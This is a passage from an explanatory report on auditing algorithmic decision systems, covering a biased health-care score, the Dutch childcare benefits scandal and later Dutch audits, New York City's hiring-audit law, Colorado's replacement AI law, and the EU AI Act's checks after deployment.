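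Doctors did very little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if the hospital had picked patients at random from among those with similar scores. A difference that small could easily be chance. A final human decision doesn't help much if the person making it relies on the same misleading score.

After the researchers shared their results, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried predicting a combination of health and cost, using the same data and training process. The excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions.

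That was a very good result for an audit with no legal force, but it came from a trial. The researchers were working without pay on a better version, which they hoped the manufacturer would include in a future release. Their paper doesn't show that any patient got more care as a result.

The audited scores were from 2013 to 2015, and hospitals across the country were still using the software in 2019. Some patients had therefore probably been missing out on places for about six years. They could hardly have complained, because a patient who is passed over cannot know whether the person who got the place was sicker or healthier.

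### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2012 the Dutch tax authority told Chermaine Leysner to repay her childcare allowance going back to 2008. She was a victim of what became known as the childcare benefits scandal, which Politico recounts in *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022). From 2013 the authority looked for fraud with a self-learning algorithm that treated dual nationality and low income as major signs of risk. Officials penalised families on suspicion alone, and tens of thousands of families, many of them poor or from ethnic minorities, ended up in poverty.

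The public learned about the algorithm in 2019, six years after its launch. In 2020 the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws revealed that the authority had also kept secret blacklists for two decades. The lists mixed credible suspicions with unfounded ones, and the people on them couldn't find out why they had been listed or defend themselves. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the state offered at least 30,000 euros to each parent it had wronged.

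This was an enormous political response, but it didn't result from a routine audit and came far too late to prevent most of the damage. Journalists had no general right to the authority's records, and the families who knew most about the harm couldn't see how officials had selected them.

Leysner's letter arrived a year before the algorithm was introduced, so the scandal is hard to blame on the algorithm alone. The authority was already making ruinous demands, and the algorithm gave it a new way to choose whom to pursue. An audit of only the algorithm might have led the authority to remove nationality from the inputs without changing the demands themselves.

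### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) examines whether the Dutch government carries out its policies properly. In May 2022 it published *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022), a review of nine government algorithms, each from a different agency. It looked for a mixture of simple and complex algorithms that were in current use and had a large effect on people or a high risk of misuse. The government didn't have its own standard, so the court had written one the year before in consultation with government organisations.

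The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms and found that six didn't meet all the basic requirements (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The three that did included one that helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive. Six of the nine agencies didn't know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The office responsible for identity data couldn't check for itself whether its software judged passport photographs correctly, which could lead to discrimination. Police used the Crime Anticipation System (CAS) to forecast where and when incidents were likely, without checking it for bias.

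These findings mostly concern controls rather than effects on people. The Court reported that police hadn't checked CAS for bias, not that CAS was biased. The rules for awarding housing benefit failed the audit because of weak IT controls, but that doesn't show how many tenants received the wrong amount. Such weaknesses could still affect many people. The wider benefits system that includes those rules pays 15.8 billion euros a year to 5.7 million households, according to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

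The Court makes recommendations to ministers and parliament. The agencies responded very differently. The minister for digital affairs promised immediate action. In a reply published by the Algemene Rekenkamer (2022), she wrote that the agencies had started reducing the remaining risks and were learning from those that had passed. The Court called the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because they seemed to conflict with the minister's intentions.

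### What happened after 2022

In June 2022 the justice minister told the Tweede Kamer that police would use the Court's recommendations to improve CAS. Later that year the minister told the chamber that the Court had tested CAS against the wrong privacy law, the general data protection rules instead of the law on police data. The objection may have been fair about privacy, but it didn't address the complaint about bias.

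By early 2026, police had stopped using CAS after about ten years. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme’*, justice minister van Weel (2026) told parliament that the system no longer met current standards and wasn't worth the effort of repairing. Its practical value had never been clear. Until 2022, it had used neighbourhood statistics on income and population as well as crime reports.

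Van Weel attributes the end of CAS to the police's own programme of quality checks, which had begun about 18 months earlier, and doesn't mention the Court. The audit may have helped to bring about those checks, but he gave his explanation nearly four years after the audit was published. The end of CAS is therefore hard to count as a clear success for the audit.

The Court had also criticised a migration algorithm that searches for foreigners' records by the sound of their names. In September 2024 it told parliament that it rated the remaining risk as high, because of poor supervision of contractors, no checks for bias and weak IT management (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2024). It was auditing the algorithm again. This is one of the few examples of a second audit of the same system, which is the obvious way to learn whether a fix has lasted.

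Not all other agencies had learned from the nine cases. In July 2024 the Dutch privacy regulator warned that government agencies were still widely using discriminatory algorithms, according to DutchNews' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). That October the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested. Agencies had not properly assessed the risks of about half of the systems and had listed only 5 percent of them in the public register, as DutchNews reported in *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). The Court added that agencies had an incentive not to classify systems as high-risk, because those systems would then have to meet the strict requirements of the EU AI Act.

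In May 2026 the Court published an audit of another police system, iTrechter, which analyses data from roadside number-plate cameras. If a vehicle's movements match a profile of criminal behaviour, officers receive an alert and decide whether to act on it. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* covers 48 possible risks and concludes that police controlled most of them fully or in part. As safeguards, a prosecutor has to approve each profile before police use it, and no profile can run for more than a year.

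But four years after the Court had criticised CAS over bias, police still had no measures against indirect discrimination, the European equivalent of disparate impact, for another algorithm. They also hadn't carried out the privacy assessment that the law requires. In about half of the profiles that the Court examined, police hadn't explicitly stated why they needed the personal data, according to the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Beantwoording vragen Tweede Kamer over het Verantwoordingsonderzoek 2025* (2026).

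An audit of iTrechter's effects would also have been very difficult, because police didn't record what its alerts led to. Nobody could calculate how many alerts the police had followed up, or how many of those had produced a useful result.

A newer Dutch method could make audits of welfare systems easier. In 2025 the government's economic research bureau, the national statistics office and the employee insurance agency developed a scan for unequal treatment. The interior ministry (Ministerie van BZK) describes it in *Bijlage bij Kamerbrief beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*. The scan links the insurance agency's case records to the statistics office's data on sex and migration background, without letting the agency see the sensitive data. It can also measure inequalities that come from officials' own choices.

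The three organisations have tried the scan on an algorithm used for people on unemployment benefit. The ministry doesn't report the results, but it is working out how to offer the scan to the whole government. If agencies repeated the scan every year, they could see whether a gap had closed and whether it had reopened after the next update.

### Why some audits worked better than others

All the cases attracted attention, but they differed in who could compel a change and how hard the change was to make.

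| | Access | Power to compel change | Main remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial analysis | Black-box | None | New versions of the software | Fewer errors on the audited task within seven months |
| Health-care score | Detailed records from a hospital | None | A different outcome to predict | 84 percent less bias in a trial |
| Childcare benefits | No general right to records for journalists | Parliament | Compensation for families | The government resigned and offered payments |
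| Nine Dutch algorithms | Official access for the Court | Ministers and parliament, but not the Court | Better controls and bias checks | Mixed, with one police system gone by 2026 |

Publicity clearly helped with facial analysis, where customers could read which company had done badly, but it isn't enough by itself. Broward County changed nothing after ProPublica's audit of COMPAS, though that audit was at least as famous.

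Access mattered most for finding the cause of a problem. Black-box tests were enough to embarrass IBM, but they probably would not have revealed that a health-care score disadvantaged Black patients because it predicted the cost of care. The researchers needed medical records to find that. Knowing the cause let them suggest a specific repair to the manufacturer, which is much more useful than a general complaint about bias.

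The audits that got the quickest results had no authority behind them. But in both the facial analysis and health-care cases, the fix was fairly cheap and made the product better for the people who bought it. More accurate software is easier to sell, and a hospital that wants to help its sickest patients has good reason to want a score that identifies them. Twitter's response to an audit followed the same pattern. *Can AI be Auditable?* reports that the company stopped cropping most picture previews after outside researchers and its own staff found that its automatic cropping favoured white faces. Twitter could fix the problem by showing people the whole picture.

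A welfare office or police force may have less to gain from a correction. Investigating a flagged family properly takes staff time, and the benefit goes mainly to the family. Dropping an algorithm can also have drawbacks. The Netherlands Court of Audit pointed out that when the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal care budgets, officials had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. When a change would burden the organisation and benefit somebody else, a regulator or court probably has to force it.

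This conclusion rests on a few well-known cases. Audits that achieve nothing are less likely to become well known, so the true success rate could be much lower. Obermeyer and colleagues warned that their experience with a cooperative manufacturer might not be typical. Even Raji and Buolamwini (2023), in *Actionable Auditing Revisited*, wrote that they still struggled to understand the real-world effect of such audits.

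### What a late remedy can't repair

The Dutch scandal shows a serious problem with relying mainly on audits after deployment. If an office wrongly cuts off 100 families a month, an audit that finds the error after three months comes too late for 300 families, and one that finds it after six years comes too late for 7,200. The harm to each family also grows over time. A family that misses one month's rent may catch up when the money arrives, but a payment several years later can't restore the life a family had before it lost its home.

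In the Dutch case, anyone who read the list of risk indicators before the launch could have spotted and objected to the use of dual nationality as a sign of fraud. For this kind of defect, a check in advance would have been faster and cheaper than measuring the damage. Supporters of ex post audits could still reasonably argue that the case shows what happens without them, since an auditor who compared repayment demands by nationality in 2013 might have found the problem within months.

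Neither kind of check on the algorithm would have helped Leysner, because the algorithm did not yet exist when she received a single letter demanding that she repay several years of allowance. A rule requiring officials to establish fraud before demanding repayment could have helped her. It would also have protected families the algorithm selected later, whether or not an auditor had discovered the bias.

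Compensation is difficult to organise even when a government accepts that it did wrong. Officials have to work out whom they harmed, what each person lost and how much of it money can replace. Good records would make this easier, but families would still have to live with their debts until they were paid. The Dutch state calls its large compensation schemes "recovery operations", and in May 2025 the Algemene Rekenkamer, the national audit office, listed them among the policies for which ministers needed better plans.

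## What happened when New York City and Colorado legislated on decision software?

Journalists, academics and public watchdogs carried out the audits described so far on their own initiative. In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction to make employers commission audits of their hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). Colorado passed a broader law on decision software in 2024, but before it took effect, the state replaced it with one that doesn't require audits.

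### What New York City requires

Local Law 144 covers *automated employment decision tools*. These are programs that use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, rank or classify people, and that substantially help an employer choose whom to hire or promote. The job must be linked to an office in the city, and the law covers screening as well as the final choice. It doesn't cover searches for people who haven't applied for a specific job, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The law would therefore not apply to the recruiter's agent described earlier, which searched professional profiles and wrote to 40 people.

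An independent auditor must examine the tool no more than a year before the employer uses it. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the ratio compares how often people in each group score above the median. The auditor can't work for the employer or the tool's vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. But the employer can choose the auditor, and the city doesn't approve or license auditors. Cen and Alur point out that the law leaves the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

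The employer must then post a summary online, including the ratios and the number of people whose sex or race the auditor didn't know. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses. A general notice on the company's careers page is enough. Applicants can ask for a different kind of assessment, but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as disability law, requires one.

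Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that continues for a year could cost up to $547,500. Wright and colleagues note that the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job advertisement.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 every year and keep using the same tool without breaking the law. Antidiscrimination laws still apply, but a different agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights, handles those complaints. Local Law 144 relies on publicity. In theory, applicants avoid employers with biased tools, and employers then demand fairer tools from vendors.

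### Who decides whether the law applies

Under New York City's rules, a tool "substantially" helps with a decision only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion supported by people or other evidence. In practice, the employer decides whether its tool meets this definition.

Suppose a company gives equal weight to a program's score, a recruiter's rating of the résumé and a short written test. The company needs no audit because the program doesn't count for more than either of the others, even though its score could decide every close case. A competitor that gives the same program half of the total weight does need one. Applicants can't see the weights at either company, and the law gives them no formal way to challenge the employer's judgement.

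About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. The study doesn't show that the 95 percent of employers without a posted audit were breaking the law. Such an employer may not use a tool of this kind, may have decided that its tool is outside the definition, or may have commissioned an audit and kept the results to itself. The researchers call this situation *null compliance*, because outsiders can't tell from a missing audit whether the employer has done anything wrong.

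The search also tested the theory that applicants would use the information. Consumer Reports, one of the organisations behind the study, concludes in *New Research* that job seekers can't be expected to find the notices and audits. Someone applying for 50 jobs is unlikely to look through 50 websites for a table of ratios, and may not be able to afford to turn down an employer because of those ratios.

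Employers have good reasons to avoid the law's requirements. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant's lawyer, so in Shavell's terms publishing increases the probability that someone sues, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fines. A company that publishes nothing mainly risks the fine. If it estimates a 1 percent chance of being fined the full $547,500, its expected cost is only about $5,500 a year.

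### What the published audits measured

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months, in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. Only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had posted an audit, although more than 98 percent use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Some of that software wouldn't meet the law's definition, so companies that use it without posting an audit aren't necessarily breaking the law.

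In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding by Wright and colleagues that 96 percent of the ratios in their sample were above 0.8, because one audit reports ratios for many groups. If an audit had 20 ratios, each with an independent 4 percent chance of being below 0.8, the chance of at least one low ratio would be 1 − 0.96²⁰, or 56 percent. One low ratio is therefore weak evidence against a tool, particularly if the group is small.

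A high ratio can be just as unreliable, because 83 percent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. A few lacked it for more applicants than they had it for. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *a* applicants are known to belong to a group, *s* of them succeeded, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, the group's true success rate must be somewhere in this range:

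*s/(a + x) ≤ success rate ≤ (s + x)/(a + x)*

Suppose 30 percent of men advance, along with 110 of 400 women, or 27.5 percent. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is a comfortable 0.92. But another 200 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 200 were women who didn't advance, the women's rate would be 110/600 and the ratio 0.61. If all were women who advanced, the rate would be 310/600 and the ratio 1.72.

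Under this extreme assumption, 70 percent of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. The share falls to 28 percent under the assumption that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones in sex and race. The second figure is more realistic, but people who decline to state their race may well differ from people who state it.

Some audits revealed almost nothing about real applicants. Auditors used test data in 16 percent of the reports. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. In another audit, the test data produced the same success rate for every group.

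Employers can also share an audit that pools their records. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted results for HireVue's tools that seem to come partly from the same analyses. Each employer can set its own passing score, so a pooled ratio of 0.9 might hide one employer at 0.95 and another at 0.7. Readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

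Tools were also hard to track over time. The researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some employers or auditors had posted the new audit at the same web address, overwriting the old one. Nobody can establish from these documents whether the law made any hiring fairer.

### Enforcement by complaint

The New York State Comptroller audited how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

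The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, but the Comptroller found that 75 percent of test calls to its 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator advised one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under the law and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

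A better hotline would be of limited help, because the department's guide asks people to give the name and type of the tool, and an applicant who received no notice would seldom know either.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how companies had posted the results. The department took the companies' names from lists that researchers had compiled, and all 32 had published audits. So the review didn't cover employers that had published nothing, where the most serious violations would probably be.

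The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff and ask for demonstrations of tools where appropriate. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. It cited limited resources and said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It was unlikely to find such evidence while complaints were being misrouted and it was not pursuing employers that stayed silent.

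In 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani increased the department's budget and staff, and it gained a research and analytics division. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, was known for aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's November alert to companies, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), advises them to expect more complex investigations and to list their automated hiring tools. The City Council held its first citywide hearing on AI in October. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) describes Levine's strategy as enforcing existing laws and strengthening the city's power to challenge technology companies.

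This gives Local Law 144 a better chance than it has had so far, but much of the new activity concerns consumers. A bill introduced on 12 November would let the department act faster against businesses that take unfair advantage of customers. It would probably do little for job applicants, because they aren't customers. Even with more investigators, the department can't make an employer publish an audit if its tool really is outside the definition.

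### Colorado replaces its law

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, relied mostly on rules meant to prevent harm in advance. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to guard against discrimination. Deployers would also have needed risk management programmes and impact assessments. Writing an assessment would at least have made a company consider how its system might treat different groups.

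Businesses objected to the breadth of these duties, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM. National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) describes two years of delays and failed amendments, followed by a federal lawsuit. xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded, brought the suit. The act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. The attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed he wouldn't enforce it that summer, and an executive order from President Trump against state AI laws added to the uncertainty, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

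On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* that xAI's lawsuit could delay this law too. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave 1 January as the starting date in *A view from DC* on 20 November.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care and essential government services. A tool counts if its output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the result. This definition is much broader than New York City's. A score that makes up a third of a hiring decision would almost certainly count in Colorado, but not in New York City.

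California has also chosen a narrower test. Its privacy rules, which take effect on the same day, cover only systems that make significant decisions without real human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan explains that people subject to these systems can generally either opt out or appeal to someone with authority to overturn the decision, although there are exceptions, including for some hiring tools.

Colorado's law has wide exemptions. It doesn't apply to technology for preventing fraud, so it could well exclude the welfare office's fraud score. Hospitals are mostly exempt except when they act as employers or decide who gets financial help, so a hospital using a score like the one Obermeyer and colleagues audited would have to do little more than give patients a general notice.

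### What people can do after a decision

Under Colorado's new law, a company must tell people that it uses an automated tool, but a prominent public notice is enough. If the tool contributes to a rejection or another bad outcome, the company must write to the person within 30 days. The letter must describe the decision and the tool's part in it, and explain how to find out which tool it was, who made it and what kinds of personal data it used.

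The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review. The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, and must look at the original evidence rather than simply follow the tool. This is a good standard, but the company only has to offer a review "to the extent commercially reasonable". A company with 20,000 rejected applicants might argue that it can't afford to review them all.

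Only the attorney general can enforce these rights. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. People can still sue under Colorado's older discrimination laws, and the new law divides fault between the developer and the deployer according to what each did wrong.

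Supporters see this as a better way to regulate AI. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) says the revised law shifts attention from the technology to its real-world outcomes. The letters and reviews do this, since they respond to something that has happened to a person. But the law doesn't require an audit, an impact assessment or any count of how different groups fared, so it regulates each outcome separately.

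The attorney general's draft rules of 6 October drew objections from both sides. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued that some of the rules went beyond the law and were unworkable. He asked for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules were published. The attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw replied that such a promise isn't binding and that nobody had defined those words. His complaint is reasonable, since the final rules may appear only days before companies have to follow them. EPIC, a privacy group, joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in asking for stronger rules, and testified at the public hearing on 26 October.

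### Can these rights replace audits?

Suppose the hiring company from the earlier example operates in Colorado. Its program advanced 300 of 1,000 men and 80 of 400 women, an impact ratio of 0.67, partly because it marks down career breaks. The company sends 1,020 rejection letters, including one to a woman who spent three years at home with her children. She learns that a program scored her application, but the law itself doesn't clearly entitle her to the reasons for the score. The right to correction doesn't help her either, because the data about her career break is accurate and the right doesn't cover scores.

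An applicant whom the program marked down for a career break can ask for a review, and the reviewer may decide to interview her. But neither of them knows that women advanced at two-thirds the rate of men, because nobody was required to calculate it. The program will mark down the next applicant with a career break in the same way.

Even successful reviews would leave most of the gap in place. If one in ten rejected applicants asked for a review and half of those succeeded, another 35 men and 16 women would advance, and the impact ratio would rise only to 0.72. If rejected men were twice as likely as rejected women to ask, the ratio would fall to 0.65, and the right to a review would make the gap slightly worse.

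Individual rights do have advantages over an audit. They can help someone within weeks, and they work for groups too small for statistical analysis. New York's law doesn't require audits to cover disability, but in Colorado a rejected applicant who uses a wheelchair could ask for a person to review the application. Rights are also better at catching errors that affect one person, such as a criminal record that belongs to someone else with the same name.

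But the attorney general would need something close to an audit to find out whether the rights work. Nobody can tell from a single file whether reviewers routinely follow the program. Somebody has to count how many reviews changed the decision, and for whom, and check whether the reviewers had the evidence in front of them. From 2028, the attorney general must report each year on enforcement actions and on the time companies got to fix violations, but the law doesn't require anyone to report the number of letters, reviews or reversals.

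Colorado could add such a count fairly cheaply, because companies will already have to keep records for three years to prove that they complied. Companies could ask applicants to state their sex and race voluntarily, store the answers where recruiters can't see them, and send yearly totals to the attorney general. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that an enforcement agency publish all audits in one place and that employers keep old audits available, which would prevent the overwriting they found in New York. Colorado's definition would also close New York's main loophole, which lets an employer escape an audit by giving the program slightly less weight.

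## What does European law check once a system is in use?

Colorado dropped its impact assessments in 2026, while the European Union kept its own but postponed them. Under the EU AI Act, most checks come before anyone uses a system, and the companies involved carry out most of them. Once a system is in use, the Act relies on monitoring by the developer, reports of serious incidents, and complaints. It doesn't require an outside auditor to find out how a hiring program or credit score has affected people.

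Suppose an Irish software company trains a credit-scoring model and sells it to banks in four EU countries. At one bank, 60 percent of applicants with a certain income and level of debt get a loan. In three neighbourhoods where many immigrants live, only 36 percent of applicants with the same income and debt get one. If 2,000 such applicants from those neighbourhoods apply in a year, about 480 fewer get a loan than would at the 60 percent rate.

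### Before the first loan

The software company, which the Act calls the *provider*, has to carry out a *conformity assessment*. This checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy, documentation and human oversight. The company also has to look for bias in its training data. It can do all of this itself for a credit-scoring system, even though credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III). According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, only biometric systems on that list currently involve outside assessors, so a facial recognition system may need an outside examination before anyone can sell it.

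Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, the bank, as the deployer, must then write a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before it deploys the system. This duty applies mainly to public bodies and companies that provide public services, but the law firm Freshfields explains that it also covers anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance.

Like most impact assessments, this one is a forecast. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, argues in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) that the whole Act works this way, keeping harmful applications off the market instead of judging afterwards whether companies behaved properly. He regards the Act as mainly a product safety law that pays limited attention to fundamental rights. The Act includes the assessment only because the European Parliament pushed for it, and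 he calls the lack of a model for carrying one out the "elephant in the room".

The bank has to update the forecast when the bank itself considers that something relevant has changed, which can make the forecast more like an audit. A careful bank might compare approval rates by neighbourhood every year and revise the document, but a less careful one could never revise it. The 2026 amendments also require the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, to produce a questionnaire that simplifies the assessment, and they let banks refer to their existing data protection assessments. This will save work, though a questionnaire also makes it easier to complete the assessment without thinking about the three neighbourhoods.

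### Monitoring by the company that made the score

Once banks are using the score, the software company has to keep monitoring it. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to actively collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, not just when a customer complains.

This monitoring is meant to check that the system still meets the Act's technical requirements. A credit score could predict defaults as accurately as it did on the first day and still lead banks to reject too many people from three neighbourhoods. The banks also hold the approval records that would reveal this disparity. Article 72 allows deployers to supply data but does not specify which data the provider needs.

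The Commission originally had the power to impose a template for monitoring plans. The 2026 law removed that power and instead calls for guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. A compulsory template could have made every credit-scoring company report approval rates in the same format, so that auditors could compare them. The European Union cites flexibility for companies as a benefit of dropping the compulsory template.

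### When discrimination counts as a serious incident

A provider must report serious incidents to the *market surveillance authority*, the national regulator that polices products on sale. For a bank's own systems, this authority is normally the financial supervisor. Serious incidents include deaths, damage to infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would limit that last category to breaches that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, because authorities would otherwise receive too many reports to handle. Its examples of reportable cases include a credit score that excludes people who live in certain neighbourhoods or have names from a certain region, so the Irish company would probably have to report the gap. It probably wouldn't have to report a case in which the score wrongly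 marked just one applicant as unreliable.

The draft also leaves out harm caused by unexpected errors by the people using a system. If loan officers at the bank overruled low scores for applicants from most areas but not from those three, the customers would face the same gap, but the software company might not have to report it.

Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the company must report the incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is two days if the same breach is occurring simultaneously in at least three member states, and this company has customers in four. The company must then investigate, and it must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that might obscure the cause. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and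 must inform the bodies that protect fundamental rights.

These deadlines are strict, but they start only when the company knows of a problem. Nobody has to compare approval rates by neighbourhood, so the company may never discover a gap. The duty even gives it a reason not to check closely, because it would have to report any gap it found within days. A compulsory audit would remove that incentive.

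### Who can order a test

The Act comes closest to an outside audit in Article 77. The original text let national bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, demand documents about high-risk systems directly. Under the amended text, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77* prints with the original, they must go through the market surveillance authority, which must get the documents from the provider or deployer where necessary. The bodies keep any direct powers they have under other laws.

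If the documents aren't enough to establish whether someone's rights were infringed, the rights body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system, and the authority must do so within a reasonable time. In the credit example, an equality body could ask for a paired test with invented applicants who differ only in their address. If applicants in the three neighbourhoods scored lower, the equality body would have good evidence that the address was the cause. It would still need the bank's decision records to learn how many real people had lost loans.

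The request must give reasons, so somebody, perhaps a rejected applicant, also has to suspect the score first. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people the right to a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the main elements of that decision. This goes further than the letter Colorado will require, because the bank must explain the decision as well as disclose that it used a tool.

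The right may add little for borrowers, however, because it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, it is secondary to the equivalent right in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender relies on it heavily. The new right should matter more where a person makes the final decision and the GDPR's rules on automated decisions don't apply.

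Any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act can also complain to the market surveillance authority, according to Steptoe, another law firm. A consumer group that had collected 50 similar refusals could make a stronger case than one applicant, who sees only her own letter.

| Step | Who does the work | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity assessment | Software company | Not required for a credit score |
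| Rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Bank | Not required |
| Monitoring (Article 72) | Software company | Not required |
| Incident report (Article 73) | Software company | Possible if the authority follows it up |
| Documents and tests (Article 77) | Rights body and market surveillance authority | Possible if the documents leave doubt |
| Complaint (Article 85) | Applicant or organisation | Possible if the authority investigates |
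| Explanation (Article 86) | Bank | None |

Either company could hire an auditor voluntarily, and the 2026 law makes it easier to test for bias. A new Article 4a allows deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Banks previously had a much weaker legal basis for doing this. Deployers can use the exception only if other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be good enough. They must also delete the sensitive data afterwards and give no other party access to it. The ban on access protects customers, but it could also exclude an independent auditor. The article also states that it doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias.

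### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include credit, hiring and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The main reasons it gave were that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

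The Commission had wanted the rules' start date to depend on when the standards were finished. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary of the changes, reports that the Parliament and the member states' governments both insisted on fixed dates instead. Companies can plan for a fixed date, but the rules will now take effect whether or not the standards are good enough by then.

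The delay covers the conformity assessment and the rights impact assessment. It doesn't cover monitoring, incident reports, the powers of rights bodies, complaints or explanations, all of which have applied since 2 August 2026. Most of these later duties will probably have little effect before December 2027, because they concern high-risk systems, and legislators also postponed the articles that define a high-risk system and the requirements that a provider is supposed to monitor. Formally, though, Europe currently has the checks that follow deployment without those that precede it, which is roughly what supporters of ex post regulation want.

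The Act also exempts older systems. If the Irish company puts its score on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to the score only if the company later changes the design significantly. One sale before that date is enough, and the company can then keep selling the same model to new banks. The exemption covers the whole regulation except its outright bans, so the company would seem to escape the monitoring and reporting duties as well as the assessment.

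This exemption is defensible for checks before use, because redoing the paperwork for every product already on sale would be expensive. It makes much less sense for checks afterwards, because a score that banks have used for five years has a long record of decisions for an auditor to examine. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030, so a welfare office that bought its fraud score in 2026 could use it for four years before the Act's requirements apply. Anti-discrimination and data protection law apply in the meantime, as they did during the Dutch benefits scandal.

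### What the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked for

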